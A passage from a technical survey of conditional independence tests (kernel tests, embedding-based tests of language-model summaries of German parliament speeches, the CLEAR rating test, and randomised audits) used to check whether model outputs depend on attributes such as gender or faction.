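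### Building the statistic

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) introduced the kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) test in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*. (It is the 2011 test whose proof has the gap that Sutherland asked about.) In the version that He and colleagues study, the test has four steps:

1. On a training set, estimate the embeddings of A and of Y given Z.
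2. On separate test records, compute the similarity of every pair's A values and subtract the similarity that Z predicts. Do the same for Y.
3. For each pair, multiply the two results together, and then multiply by the similarity of the pair's Z values.
4. Average over all pairs.

Step 2 is called centring. For records i and j, the centred similarity of A is

K_A(i, j) = k(aᵢ, aⱼ) − μ(aⱼ | zᵢ) − μ(aᵢ | zⱼ) + m(zᵢ, zⱼ),

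where m(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the average similarity of two independent draws of A, one given zᵢ and one given zⱼ. The statistic is then

KCIₙ = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ k_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) K_A(i, j) K_Y(i, j),

with the sum running over all pairs of different records.

With linear kernels for A and Y, the centred similarities are products of residuals. In the earlier hiring example, one woman had residuals of 0.7 for gender and −6 for her rating. Suppose another woman has residuals of 0.6 and −5, and the two women's résumés have a similarity of 0.9. The pair contributes 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.6) × (−6 × −5), or about 11.3, which is positive because both women received lower ratings than the regression predicted.

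*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) uses the wild bootstrap to set a threshold. This method gives each record a random sign, multiplies each pair's contribution by the signs of its two records, and recomputes the sum. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic would get if the contributions had no tendency to be positive.

### What a value of zero means

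He and colleagues prove that A and Y are conditionally independent given Z if and only if

E[w(Z) (f(A) − E[f(A) | Z]) (g(Y) − E[g(Y) | Z])] = 0

for all functions f, g and w whose squares have finite averages. Here f and g pick out some feature of A and Y, and w gives more weight to some values of Z than to others. Each kernel comes with its own collection of functions, and the population value of KCI is zero exactly when the equation holds for every f, g and w in the three collections. If the collections are rich enough to approximate all functions of this kind, a property called L²-universality, then a population value of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. Gaussian kernels have this property. Linear kernels do not, so they cannot detect a dependence such as Y = A² + noise.

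The GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. With linear kernels for A and Y and k_Z equal to 1 for every pair, the population KCI is the square of the average covariance that the GCM estimates. Setting k_Z(z, z′) = w(z)w(z′) gives the weighted version. Unlike KCI, the GCM keeps the sign of the covariance and divides the covariance by its standard error. If A or Y consists of several numbers, the GCM takes the largest covariance, whereas KCI adds up the squares of all the covariances.

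A more local kernel on Z prevents covariances of opposite sign from cancelling. In the example of managers and non-managers, the average product of residuals was −0.05 in one group and +0.05 in the other. Let k_Z be 1 for two applicants in the same group and 0 otherwise. Pairs within either group then contribute 0.0025 on average, because (−0.05)² and 0.05² are both 0.0025. Half of all pairs are in the same group and the rest contribute 0, so KCI is 0.00125.

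### If the monitor knew the true embeddings

He and colleagues show that a test with the true embeddings would be valid at every sample size. Suppose no value's similarity to itself exceeds 1, as with Gaussian kernels. The test rejects when

KCIₙ > 32 √(ln(1/α) / (n − 1)).

Under the null hypothesis, the pairs' contributions average zero, and none can exceed 16 in absolute value. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value, then keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. If the kernels are L²-universal, the power against any fixed dependent distribution approaches 1. The threshold is very conservative. It is 0.55 at 10,000 records and a 5% level, even though the population value of KCI with Gaussian kernels cannot exceed 1.

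This does not contradict Shah and Peters's theorem, because someone who knows the true embeddings from L²-universal kernels knows the distributions of A given Z and of Y given Z. In the hidden-digit example, the true embedding of A would already depend on the thirtieth decimal of Z. He et al. conclude that testing with KCI is difficult only because the embeddings must be estimated. Knowing one of them would be enough, and a monitor who sets A at random knows the embedding of A, but a monitor with only logs has to estimate both.

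### How estimation errors cause false alarms

Let Δ_A(z) and Δ_Y(z) be the errors of the two estimated embeddings. When A and Y are conditionally independent, the expected value of the statistic is not zero but

E[k_Z(Z, Z′) ⟨Δ_A(Z), Δ_A(Z′)⟩ ⟨Δ_Y(Z), Δ_Y(Z′)⟩],

where Z′ is an independent copy of Z and the angle brackets measure how well two errors line up. Pogodin and colleagues explain why this tends to be positive. Errors usually vary smoothly with Z, so two records with similar Z have similar errors, and k_Z gives these pairs the most weight.

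In the earlier example of requests that contain a table, both regressions were off by 0.1 in the same direction. With linear kernels and k_Z equal to 1, the expected value of KCI is 0.01², or 0.0001. The 5% threshold is about 2.8/n, which is 0.00028 at 10,000 records and 0.000028 at 100,000. The expected value stays the same while the threshold shrinks, so the false-alarm rate approaches 100% as the monitor tests more records with the same regressions. The wild bootstrap does not correct for this, because its random signs remove the errors' positive average from the simulated values that set the threshold.

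If the two regressions miss unrelated features, their errors cancel out in the GCM's average. A local kernel on Z removes this protection if it separates requests by those features, just as it prevented cancellation for managers and non-managers. KCI's ability to detect more kinds of dependence therefore also makes it sensitive to more kinds of error.

He and colleagues derive bounds that require the expected value under the null hypothesis to shrink faster than 1/n, much like the product condition for the GCM. But embeddings are harder to learn than averages. Pogodin and colleagues report that, with a universal kernel, the best possible rate for the estimation error is m^(−1/4) for m training records, and that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. Their proof that the wild bootstrap works in large samples requires m to grow faster than n², even in the smoothest case it covers. Ignoring constants,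 that means over a million training records for 1,000 test records. The condition may be stricter than necessary, because the proof bounds the two errors separately instead of multiplying them.

### Choosing the kernel on Z

Earlier work often used the same kernel for comparing values of Z as for the regressions. He and colleagues show that this can be a poor choice, using a simulation in which Z is standard normal and

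A = cos(Z) + 0.1 × noise, Y = exp(Z) + 0.1 × noise.

The two noises are independent under the null hypothesis and have correlation sin(βz) at Z = z under the alternative. This correlation is positive for some values of z, negative for others and zero on average. The kernels on A and Y are linear, and the kernel on Z is Gaussian with width ℓ.

Positive and negative correlations cancel if the width ℓ is too large, and hardly any pairs count as similar if it is too small. He and colleagues give an exact formula for KCI in this example. With β = 3, KCI is about 5 times as large at a width of 0.3 as at a width of 1, and about 73 times as large as at a width of 2. The best width depends on how quickly the correlation changes with Z, which is unrelated to how quickly the averages of A and Y change.

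They propose choosing the kernel that maximises the ratio of KCI to its standard deviation on the training set, since this ratio largely determines the test's power. In the simulation with β = 3 and 200 test records, the GCM had few false alarms but failed to detect the dependence. KCI often missed it too with the usual kernel, but rarely with the chosen one.

The gain in power can come with more false alarms. With 200 training records, the false-alarm rate rose sharply for a range of kernel widths, and maximising the ratio tends to select widths in that range. This is because the procedure favours kernels that make the residuals appear dependent, and the errors of poor regressions appear dependent too. With 1,000 training records, the false-alarm rate stayed under control at every width. A test of plain independence does not have this problem, because shuffling controls its false-alarm rate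 whatever kernel the monitor chooses.

A second simulation had three numbers in Z, 200 training records and 200 test records, and repeated a nominal 5% test 100 times. When A, Y and the correlation between their noises all depended on the same number in Z, the test with the chosen kernel gave false alarms 21% of the time and never missed the dependence. When each depended on a different number, it gave false alarms 10% of the time and missed the dependence 8% of the time. The 21% is far beyond chance. The 10% is weaker evidence, because a test with a true rate of 5% would give at least ten false alarms in 100 runs about 3% of the time. Choosing the kernel for power did not always increase false alarms. When everything depended on the same number, it slightly reduced them, probably because the chosen kernel ignored the two irrelevant numbers.

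### CIRCE and SplitKCI

Two attempted repairs change how the test centres A. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduced CIRCE, which centres only Y and uses the raw similarities of A. In theory this is enough, because CIRCE with suitable kernels is also zero exactly when A and Y are conditionally independent. CIRCE was designed for training neural networks whose predictions are conditionally independent of a chosen variable, and this training takes less computation because CIRCE needs only one regression.

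CIRCE works poorly as a test. Pogodin and colleagues tested it on data where Z is a random point on a circle and A and Y are each equal to Z plus a little noise. CIRCE had twice as many test records as the other tests because it needed no data for a regression of A. Even so, it reached the right false-alarm rate only when its regression had 1,000 training records, and the share of real dependence it missed approached 90% as the training set grew. The variation in A that comes from Z is much larger than the noise, and CIRCE does not remove it. KCI and SplitKCI missed almost none of the dependence. The GCM also solved this problem, with only 100 training records.

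SplitKCI, which Pogodin and colleagues propose, divides the training records for A into two halves and estimates a separate embedding from each. When it compares two records, it centres one with the first embedding and the other with the second. Part of each embedding's error is random and depends on which training records it used. In KCI this random error is multiplied by itself and produces a positive average, while in SplitKCI the two random errors are independent and their product averages to zero. The bias from the regression penalty remains. Each embedding has only half as much data, but the proven bound on the total bias is still much smaller. (The bound for KCI contains a constant above 5,000 where the one for SplitKCI has a 2, though Pogodin and colleagues doubt that such constants are realistic.)

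SplitKCI also lets the monitor use extra records of Y and Z that lack A, and a simpler kernel for the regression of A. In simulations it generally had fewer false alarms than KCI and slightly less power. In one task, the noise terms of A and Y were dependent but uncorrelated. The GCM almost never detected this dependence, while both kernel tests usually did. However, SplitKCI's false alarm rate reached the 5% level only when both regressions had more training data. With 40 numbers in Z, neither kernel test kept its false alarm rate at the intended level, although both did far better than the GCM. He et al., four of whom also worked on SplitKCI, write that SplitKCI is "far from solving the issue".

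Pogodin and colleagues also tested car insurance data that ProPublica journalists had collected from four US states. A was whether a neighbourhood had a large minority population, Y was the premium, and Z was the driver's risk. To create data that satisfy the null hypothesis, they sorted the records into 20 risk groups and shuffled premiums within each group, separately for each company and state. KCI and SplitKCI then gave false alarms about 5% of the time, and on the original data both rejected conditional independence in all four states. This supports the finding, but the shuffling also removes any relation between premium and risk within a group, which the original data may contain and the regressions could miss.

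### Kernel tests in 2026

The newest kernel tests mostly try to improve the regressions or reduce the effect of their errors. In *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026) replace kernel ridge regression, which they describe as slow when properly tuned and unreliable when not. Their test works with many kinds of regression. In simulations using regressions based on decision trees, it frequently controlled false alarms better than leading alternatives, with similar or higher power.

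He and Sutherland adapt KCI to a monitor that checks a stream of logs and may stop at any time. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary wealth and bets a share of it on each new batch of records, using a payoff based on KCI. If the null hypothesis is true and the embeddings are exact, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20.

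With estimated embeddings, the monitor can make a small gain on each batch even when conditional independence holds. He and Sutherland prove that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% × exp(S), where S is the sum, over all batches, of a bound on this gain times the share of wealth bet. The bound on the gain includes the product of the two embedding errors. If each batch adds 0.001 to S, the limit on the false-alarm rate doubles to 10% after about 700 batches, so a monitor that runs indefinitely needs embeddings that keep improving.

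In their experiments, this test had far fewer false alarms than most of the sequential tests they compared it with. The competing tests assume that the distribution of A given Z is known, but here it had to be estimated. On the car insurance data with shuffled premiums, two of the three competitors gave false alarms nearly every time. The third gave few false alarms but was slow to detect real dependence.

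*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, a survey from August 2026, describes kernel tests as powerful but sensitive to the kernel's type and width. Faster versions, which approximate the kernel with a limited set of random features, are also sensitive to the number of features.

### Failures on ordinary data

The simulations of He and colleagues don't use the hidden digits that Shah and Peters's proof relies on. The averages of A and Y are a cosine and an exponential function of Z, the noise is normal, and Z has one or three dimensions. *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?* argues that the underlying problem is the same: if a test misses part of how A and Y vary with Z, it will count that part as dependence between A and Y.

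Kernel tests control false alarms on some ordinary data. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, with 200 or 400 records and up to five numbers in Z, KCI's false-alarm rate stayed very close to the significance level. They had tuned the regressions carefully, and warned that fitting them too loosely would cause false alarms.

He and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in photographs of faces. They reran another group's test of whether one region of a face (A) helps predict a person's age (Y) when the rest of the photograph (Z) is visible. With a neural network pretrained on a large collection of images, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the hidden regions were not needed. When they trained the same network from scratch, its age predictions were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. Nobody knows the right answer for these photographs, but only the quality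 of the regression changed between the two runs.

Unlike the failures in the theorem, these false alarms can become rarer as the regressions improve. An auditor can therefore repeat the test on the same test records with progressively better regressions. If the p-value rises, regression errors probably caused at least part of the apparent dependence. If it stays low, the dependence may be real, or every regression may be missing the same feature of Z.

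## Testing text through embeddings

The tests described so far can't run directly on text. The GCM and the PCM need an accurate regression on Z, kernel tests need a suitable kernel for Z, and local permutation needs a way to group similar values of Z. Simnacher and colleagues point out that nobody can construct any of these for raw text with the guarantees the tests require, so they replace each text with an embedding and run an existing test on the embeddings.

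Let ψ(Z) be the embedding of Z and φ(Y) the embedding of the output Y. The goal of monitoring is to determine whether A and Y are independent given Z, but the test checks whether A and φ(Y) are independent given ψ(Z). Either hypothesis can be true when the other is false.

### What each embedding does to the hypothesis

Embedding the output does not cause false alarms. If A and Y are independent given Z, then so are A and anything computed from Y. This requires that the embedding model has not learned from the test records which outputs go with which values of A. Otherwise, it could pick out features of Y that match A by chance. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu et al., 2024) shows that training the embedding on separate data avoids this problem. The choice of embedding φ then affects only the test's power. If φ captures the topic of a summary but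 not its tone, the test will miss a model that summarises women's speeches more harshly.

Replacing Z with its embedding can cause false alarms. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) gives the example of an online discussion in which Z is a post, A is the politeness of a reply and Y is the votes it receives. Suppose politeness and votes are independent given the post, but the opinion in the post affects both. If the embedding captures the post's topic but not its opinion, politeness and votes will be related among posts with the same embedding. The opinion then acts as an omitted variable, like the hobby in the rugby example.

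General-purpose embeddings may often behave this way. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each document is a mixture of topics and the topics determine how likely each word is. In this model, controlling for the embedding is equivalent to controlling for the mixture of topics, which is enough only if the mixture captures everything in the text that needs controlling for.

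Simnacher and colleagues call ψ sufficient if it retains everything the text reveals about A, or everything it reveals about the embedded output. Writing ⊥ for independence, the condition is

A ⊥ Z | ψ(Z) or φ(Y) ⊥ Z | ψ(Z).

To see why the first version works, suppose that A and Y are independent given Z. Then

p(a | y, z) = p(a | z) = p(a | ψ(z)).

The first equality is the null hypothesis and the second is sufficiency. The right side is the same for all texts that share an embedding, so averaging over those texts gives p(a | y, ψ(z)) = p(a | ψ(z)). So A and Y are also independent given the embedding, and a valid test of the embedded hypothesis is also a valid test of the original one.

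If A is a yes-or-no variable, a single number, the probability that A is 1 given the text, would be sufficient. But estimating that probability accurately for every text is the regression problem that the embedding was supposed to make easier.

A monitor can't confirm from data that an embedding is sufficient, because sufficiency is itself a conditional independence hypothesis and the impossibility theorem applies to it. If a second embedding predicts A better than the first, the first has lost information about A, but if the second does no better, the first may still be insufficient because both may have lost the same information.

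An embedding can also hide a real dependence. The model described earlier favours men among managers and women among non-managers by the same margin. If the embedding drops management experience, the model's recommendations are independent of gender given the embedding, so no test that conditions on the embedding can detect the dependence.

Richer embeddings can also cause problems. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) notes that analysts turn to them because they need to retain information, but *The Confounder Trap* (2026) warns that when A is part of the text, an embedding of the full text may reveal A. For example, if a monitor embeds whole web pages, including any hidden instructions, the embeddings may differ so much that no page with an instruction is comparable to one without.

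### How large the bias can be

Thams and Lundborg derive the size of the false association for a test that, like the GCM, looks for correlation between residuals. Even with perfect regressions on the embedding, when A and Y are independent given Z the residuals have a correlation of size

|λ| √(R²_A × R²_Y).

The embedding leaves some of the variance in A unexplained, and R²_A is the share of that remaining variance that the full text would explain. R²_Y is the same share for Y. λ is the correlation between what the embedding misses about A and what it misses about Y. There is no bias if the embedding misses nothing about A or nothing about Y, or if what it misses about the two is uncorrelated.

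In the earlier example of requests that contain a table, both predictions were off by 0.1 noise standard deviations, so R² is 0.01/1.01 for both variables. With λ equal to 1, the false correlation is about 0.01.

Thams and Lundborg propose a test that allows for a stated amount of lost information. If the residuals have a correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, the ordinary test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that using the embedding instead of the full text raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by at most 10% for both A and Y. Each R² is then at most 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.091, so lost information could produce a correlation of up to 0.091. The adjusted p-value is about 0.07, and the test no longer rejects. The data cannot show that 10% is the right allowance, but a sceptical reader can use the calculation to see how much information the embedding would have to lose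 to explain the result.

### A simulation on real speeches

Simnacher and colleagues suggest using simulation to check how much the information an embedding omits matters for a given collection of texts. They took real speeches from the German parliament and summaries written by a language model, and gave the speakers invented attributes. For the simplest attribute, they computed a 32-number embedding of each speech and drew a yes or no with a probability that depended on a weighted sum of those numbers. They didn't use the summary to generate the attribute, so A and Y were independent given Z and any rejection was a false positive. They then ran the PCM with and without the embedding that had generated the attribute.

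In one setting, the Qwen embedding model generated the attribute, but the test used three other embedding models. The false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test was 6% with 1,000 records, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding an embedding trained to predict the attribute from the speech reduced the rate with 10,000 records to 38%. When the test included the Qwen embedding, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 12%.

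In another setting, the Jina embedding model generated the attribute, and leaving its embedding out did little harm, apparently because the other embeddings retained most of the relevant information. The highest false-alarm rate at 10,000 records was about 13%. Each rate comes from only 50 runs, so a test with a true rate of 5% would show 10% or more about one time in ten.

At 1,000 records, a monitor would have seen no problem in either setting. The simulation also doesn't show how much of the increase came from lost information. The test used regressions that were linear in the embeddings, and leaving out the generating embedding probably gave them the wrong form as well as less information.

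Using many embeddings also reduces the test's power. When Simnacher and colleagues made the Jina attribute depend on the summary, the test that used only the Jina embeddings detected the dependence in every run with 1,000 records. No other combination of embeddings detected it in more than about 10% of runs. With 5,000 records, the combinations that included the Jina embeddings detected it in 55% to 97% of runs.

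### Summaries of German parliament speeches

Simnacher and colleagues then tested the speakers' real attributes. Their corpus has 274,598 speeches from 1949 to 2022, with a median length of 382 words. Two language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B, summarised each speech in three or four sentences, following a prompt for a concise and objective account of the main arguments and political positions.

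The tests of gender used 50,839 speeches with Gemma's summaries and 50,796 with Qwen's. The tests of faction, or parliamentary party group, covered seven factions and used 53,978 speeches with Gemma's summaries and 53,855 with Qwen's. Simnacher and colleagues trained a small German language model to predict gender or faction from the text, using more than 118,000 other speeches for each attribute. They used the model's internal numbers as a "learned" embedding, either alone or together with four general-purpose embeddings.

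The table shows the PCM statistic, which rejects at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.645.

| Embeddings of the speech | Embeddings of the summary | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Qwen | Faction, Gemma | Faction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general | Four general | 24.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| Four general and learned | Four general and learned | 4.2 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| Four general and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
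| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 20.0 |

All sixteen tests rejected conditional independence, so both models' summaries carried information about gender and faction beyond what the test could extract from the embedded speech. But when Simnacher and colleagues added the learned embeddings, the gender statistic for Gemma fell from 24.7 to 4.2. The speeches must have contained information about gender that the four general embeddings had lost, so at least part of the first result was an artefact of those embeddings.

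### Memorisation or lost information

The remaining statistic of 4.2 could reflect memorisation, which would be a real dependence. Both summarising models learned from large collections of web text that plausibly include the parliament's published records. Alternatively, the summary may preserve a clue from the speech that all five embeddings lost, and the test would reject in either case.

Simnacher and colleagues argue that lost information probably isn't the main explanation. If the learned embedding had lost much of the information about gender, adding four general embeddings of the speech should have reduced the statistic considerably. The statistic fell only from 4.6 to 3.5 for Gemma and from 6.0 to 5.4 for Qwen, with the summary's embedding held fixed. They call these changes slight, though the first is a drop of about a quarter. They also acknowledge that the embeddings may all lack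 the same information.

The simulation gives a rough idea of how much bias to expect. With the Qwen embedding left out and the learned one included, the false-alarm rate was 38% at 10,000 records, which implies an upward shift of about 1.3 in the statistic. The same bias would shift the statistic by about 3.0 at 50,839 records, so a gender statistic of 4.2 would not be very surprising. This bias is too small to explain the faction statistics, but the bias could be larger for faction, because a speech may contain more clues to faction than to gender and the embeddings could lose more of them.

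Thams and Lundborg tested embeddings on generated text whose dependence structure they knew. They gave 3,000 newsgroup posts to a small language model, which wrote a reader's comment and a newsletter summary for each post. It wrote them in separate calls with no access to each other's output, so the comment and the summary were independent given the post. Their sentiment scores still had a correlation of 0.516, because both texts reflected the post. Adjusting for an embedding of the post should have reduced this correlation to zero. With two standard embedding models, correlations of 0.215 and 0.232 remained, and the test wrongly detected dependence with both.

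The internal activations of the model that wrote the texts did no better. This may be because Thams and Lundborg averaged them over the whole prompt, or because 3,000 posts were too few for accurate regressions. Simnacher and colleagues had far more data and an embedding trained for their question, so their bias is probably smaller. But even a small bias could matter, because the PCM computes its statistic on half of the records, about 25,400, and with that many records a correlation of only 0.026 is enough to produce a statistic of 4.2.

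Thams and Lundborg could measure the bias only because they had the model write 20 more comments and summaries for each post. When they adjusted their test to allow for the measured bias, false alarms stayed near 5%. Comparing embeddings would not have revealed the bias, because in their experiments richer embeddings exposed almost none of the lost information. This weakens Simnacher and colleagues' argument, which relies on adding four more embeddings.

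Simnacher and colleagues discuss three other possible causes of the rejections:

- The regressions may be inaccurate. They use between 768 and 1,888 numbers per speech, though the statistics did not rise with that number, as they would if this were the main cause.
- The embedding models may themselves have memorised the speeches. The fact that the results agree for Gemma and Qwen doesn't rule this out, because the tests used the same embedding models for both.
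- The records are not independent. The corpus has only 4,030 speakers, and the same people appear in both the training and test data.

The last problem could be serious for gender. Suppose each speaker gave 20 of the speeches used to compute the statistic, and the products of residuals for the same speaker had a correlation of 0.3. The true standard error would then be 2.6 times the one the test assumes, and the statistic would fall from 4.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold.

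A monitor could learn more by testing speeches that newly elected members gave after the summarising model's training ended. If the training data contained nothing about these speakers, the null hypothesis would be true for them, so rejecting it too often would reveal errors in the test. If the dependence appeared only for speakers in the training data, memorisation would be a more plausible explanation.

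Even if the dependence is real, the test does not show where in the summaries the information lies or how much there is. It also does not show that the summaries treat women or any faction unfairly. Qwen's larger statistics do not mean it is more biased than Gemma, because the statistics also depend on the embeddings and the regressions.

### What ratings depend on beyond length

A monitor does not need to embed Z if Z consists of a few recorded quantities. For example, developers train and compare language models using ratings of their responses from people or other models, and may want to know whether a rating depends on what a response says or only on its length. Here Y is the rating, A is the text of the response, and Z is a short list of numbers such as word counts. Only A needs an embedding, so the embedding cannot cause false alarms by omitting part of Z.

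Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, developed a test for this situation called CLEAR. It checks whether responses with similar content receive similarly high or low ratings for their length:

1. On half of the records, fit a regression that predicts the rating from Z.
2. On the other half, compute the residuals.
3. Connect each response to the few others whose embeddings are closest to its own.
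4. Multiply the two residuals for each connected pair and add up the products.

Apart from its sign, the statistic is

T = Σ rᵢrⱼ / √(Σ rᵢ²rⱼ²),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the residuals of a connected pair and both sums run over all such pairs. If content does not affect the average rating once Z is known, the products average zero and T is approximately standard normal. If two similar responses are rated 0.15 and 0.10 higher than their lengths predict, their product is +0.015. Many positive products suggest that content matters. The test also rejects if similar responses tend to have residuals of opposite sign.

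The PCM would have to learn from hundreds of numbers how content affects the rating, whereas CLEAR requires only the regression on Z. That regression must still be accurate enough that its mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√(nk), where n is the number of records in step 2 and k is the number of neighbours. A second version of the test swaps the two halves and combines the results, so every record contributes to the statistic.

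Liu and colleagues applied this second version to three datasets. Because the random split affects the result, they repeated each test 200 times and doubled the median p-value.

| Rating | Records | What Z contains | CLEAR p-value | PCM p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human quality scores for assistant replies | 3,400 | Lengths of prompt and reply, number of annotations | 0.0020 | 0.077 |
| Human error labels for mathematical solutions | 1,000 | Lengths, number of steps, subject, difficulty, round of data collection | 0.068 | 0.29 |
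| Preferences of an AI judge between two responses | 3,000 | Lengths, which models wrote the responses | 0.0008 | 0.21 |

The human quality scores and the preferences of the AI judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, both depended on content beyond the quantities in Z. The result for error labels was not significant, possibly because 1,000 solutions were too few. A good judge should respond to content, and the test would reject conditional independence whether the judge rewarded accuracy or flattery, so these results don't show that the raters were biased.

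To check for false alarms, Liu and colleagues kept the real texts and recorded quantities from the first and third datasets but simulated ratings that depended only on Z. At the 5% level, CLEAR rejected in 4.8% to 6.0% of cases. Some rival tests rejected in up to 81% of cases, so a rejection by one of them would have meant almost nothing, and Liu and colleagues left those tests out of the analysis of the real ratings.

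CLEAR can miss an effect whose sign changes with Z. Suppose a judge prefers bullet points in long responses and dislikes them in short ones. A long and a short response that both use bullet points may be neighbours in the embedding, but their residuals will have opposite signs. The product of those residuals is negative and can cancel the positive product from two long responses. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing neighbours that are similar in both content and Z, but how to weigh the two is an open question.

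## Audits that set the input at random

Suppose an auditor sends a model a long series of prompts and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether it includes a certain phrase. A is 1 if the phrase is there and 0 if it is not. The model answers yes (Y = 1) or no (Y = 0) by the rule

Y = A XOR h(Z),

where h assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible prompt. XOR means that Y equals A when h(Z) is 0 and is the opposite of A when h(Z) is 1. Adding the phrase therefore reverses the answer to every prompt, so the dependence is as strong as it can be.

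If no prompt occurs twice and the auditor doesn't know h, no test can be relied on to detect this dependence from the records. Suppose the value of h for every possible prompt is set by tossing another fair coin. Each record then involves a value of h that appears in no other record, so Y is a coin toss unrelated to A, Z and all the other records. Averaged over the possible choices of h, the records look exactly like independent coin flips. A valid 5% test rejects at most 5% of the time on independent coin flips, so its average power is also at most 5%, however many records there are.

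An auditor who can re-run the model can easily test for dependence by sending the same prompt again with A flipped. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed answer proves that the output depends on the phrase. If answers can vary between runs, a few more prompts are enough. Two independent yes-or-no answers from the same distribution differ at most half the time, so if the phrase had no effect, the chance that the answers to five prompts would all change is at most 1/32, or 3.1%. Ten runs, two for each prompt, can therefore reveal a dependence that a million unrepeated records would not.

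The auditor in this example chose A at random, so the records already allowed a valid test, meaning one that controls false alarms. The test had no power because the prompts never repeated, and repeating Z would provide it.

### Tests with a known distribution of A

Statisticians call the setting in which the distribution of A given Z is known "model-X", because they usually write X for the input. Shah and Peters's proof does not apply here, because it relies on a Z with the digits of A hidden in it. If a random number generator picks A after Z is fixed, using probabilities the auditor set, nothing in Z can reveal the result.

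Sutherland notes that tests in this setting can keep their level at every sample size and eventually detect every dependence. This is compatible with the XOR example because the number of records needed depends on h, and no number is large enough for every h. If h is 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones, for example, a test can learn the pattern from a modest number of records.

A standard method is the conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016). It has four steps:

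1. Choose a statistic that measures how strongly A and Y are related, and compute it on the real records.
2. For each record, draw a new value of A from its known distribution given that record's Z. Leave Y and Z unchanged.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M copies.
4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with the M copies in place of the shuffles.

If A and Y are independent given Z, learning Y does not change the distribution of A given Z. The real values of A are then one more draw from the distribution that produced the copies, so the p-value is valid at any sample size and for any statistic. The test requires no assumptions about how the model produces Y.

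In this invented example, an auditor wants test applications to resemble an employer's real ones, so a random number generator puts a woman's name on each nursing application with probability 80% and on each engineering application with probability 20%. The last column compares the model's rating with its past average for the same job.

| Job | Chance of a woman's name | Name used | Rating against past average |
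|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | Woman | −4 |
| Nurse | 80% | Woman | −2 |
| Nurse | 80% | Man | +3 |
| Engineer | 20% | Woman | −5 |
| Engineer | 20% | Man | +2 |
| Engineer | 20% | Man | +4 |

The test statistic is the total of the last column for applications with women's names, and lower totals are stronger evidence that the model rates women lower. The actual total is −11, and no other assignment of names gives a total that low. The generator produces this assignment with probability (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) × (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.016. About 16 of 999 redraws would match it, which gives a p-value of about 0.017.

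The generator must assign names randomly enough for a small p-value to be possible. If it had put women's names on all three nursing applications and men's names on all three engineering ones, the p-value would have been at least 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, for any ratings and any statistic, because that is the probability of that assignment.

The auditor doesn't have to run the model again for each redraw, since Y stays the same, but does have to recompute the statistic. *Panning for Gold* describes this as a major limitation when there are many inputs to test. An auditor who tests 1,000 phrases and divides the 5% significance level equally among them needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less for a phrase to pass, which takes at least 19,999 redraws per phrase and about 20 million computations of the statistic in all.

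*Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (Banerjee, 2025) describes a test that needs only one extra draw, A′, for each record. The test uses a kernel to compare (A, Y, Z) with (A′, Y, Z). Under the null hypothesis, the two have the same distribution, and the test uses this symmetry to set its threshold without further draws.

### Reusing the observed values

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, proposed a version that rearranges the observed values of A instead of drawing new ones. Plain shuffling would be wrong, because a woman's name is more likely on a nursing application. The test therefore chooses each arrangement with probability proportional to

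q(a₁ | z₁) × q(a₂ | z₂) × … × q(aₙ | zₙ),

where q(a | z) is the known probability of a given z and aᵢ is the value that the arrangement gives to record i.

In the hiring example, three women's names can be placed on six applications in 20 ways. The arrangement with all three on nursing applications has 63% of the total weight, while the actual one has 3.9%, so the p-value is 0.039. With thousands of records, there are too many arrangements to list. Berrett and colleagues instead start from the real data and repeatedly pair up the records at random, swapping the two values in each pair with odds calculated from q. If an engineering application has a woman's name and a nursing application has a man's, a swap is 16 times as likely as no swap.

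An auditor who has only logs must estimate q, and errors in the estimate can cause false alarms. Berrett and colleagues prove that, for both versions of the test, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus the average total variation distance between the true and assumed joint distributions of the n values of A. The proof requires the estimate and the statistic to come from separate data.

Small errors in the assumed probabilities add up over many records. Suppose each application has a woman's name with probability 50%, but the auditor assumes 51%. For 100 records, a standard inequality limits the distance between the true and assumed distributions to 0.10, so a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of at most 15%. For 1,000 records, the limits are 0.32 and 37%. These limits hold for any test statistic, and simple statistics may have much lower false-alarm rates. The permutation version's false-alarm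 rate does not exceed the nominal 5% in this example, because the error changes the weight of every arrangement by the same factor. In general, its worst-case excess over the nominal rate is never larger than that of the randomisation test.

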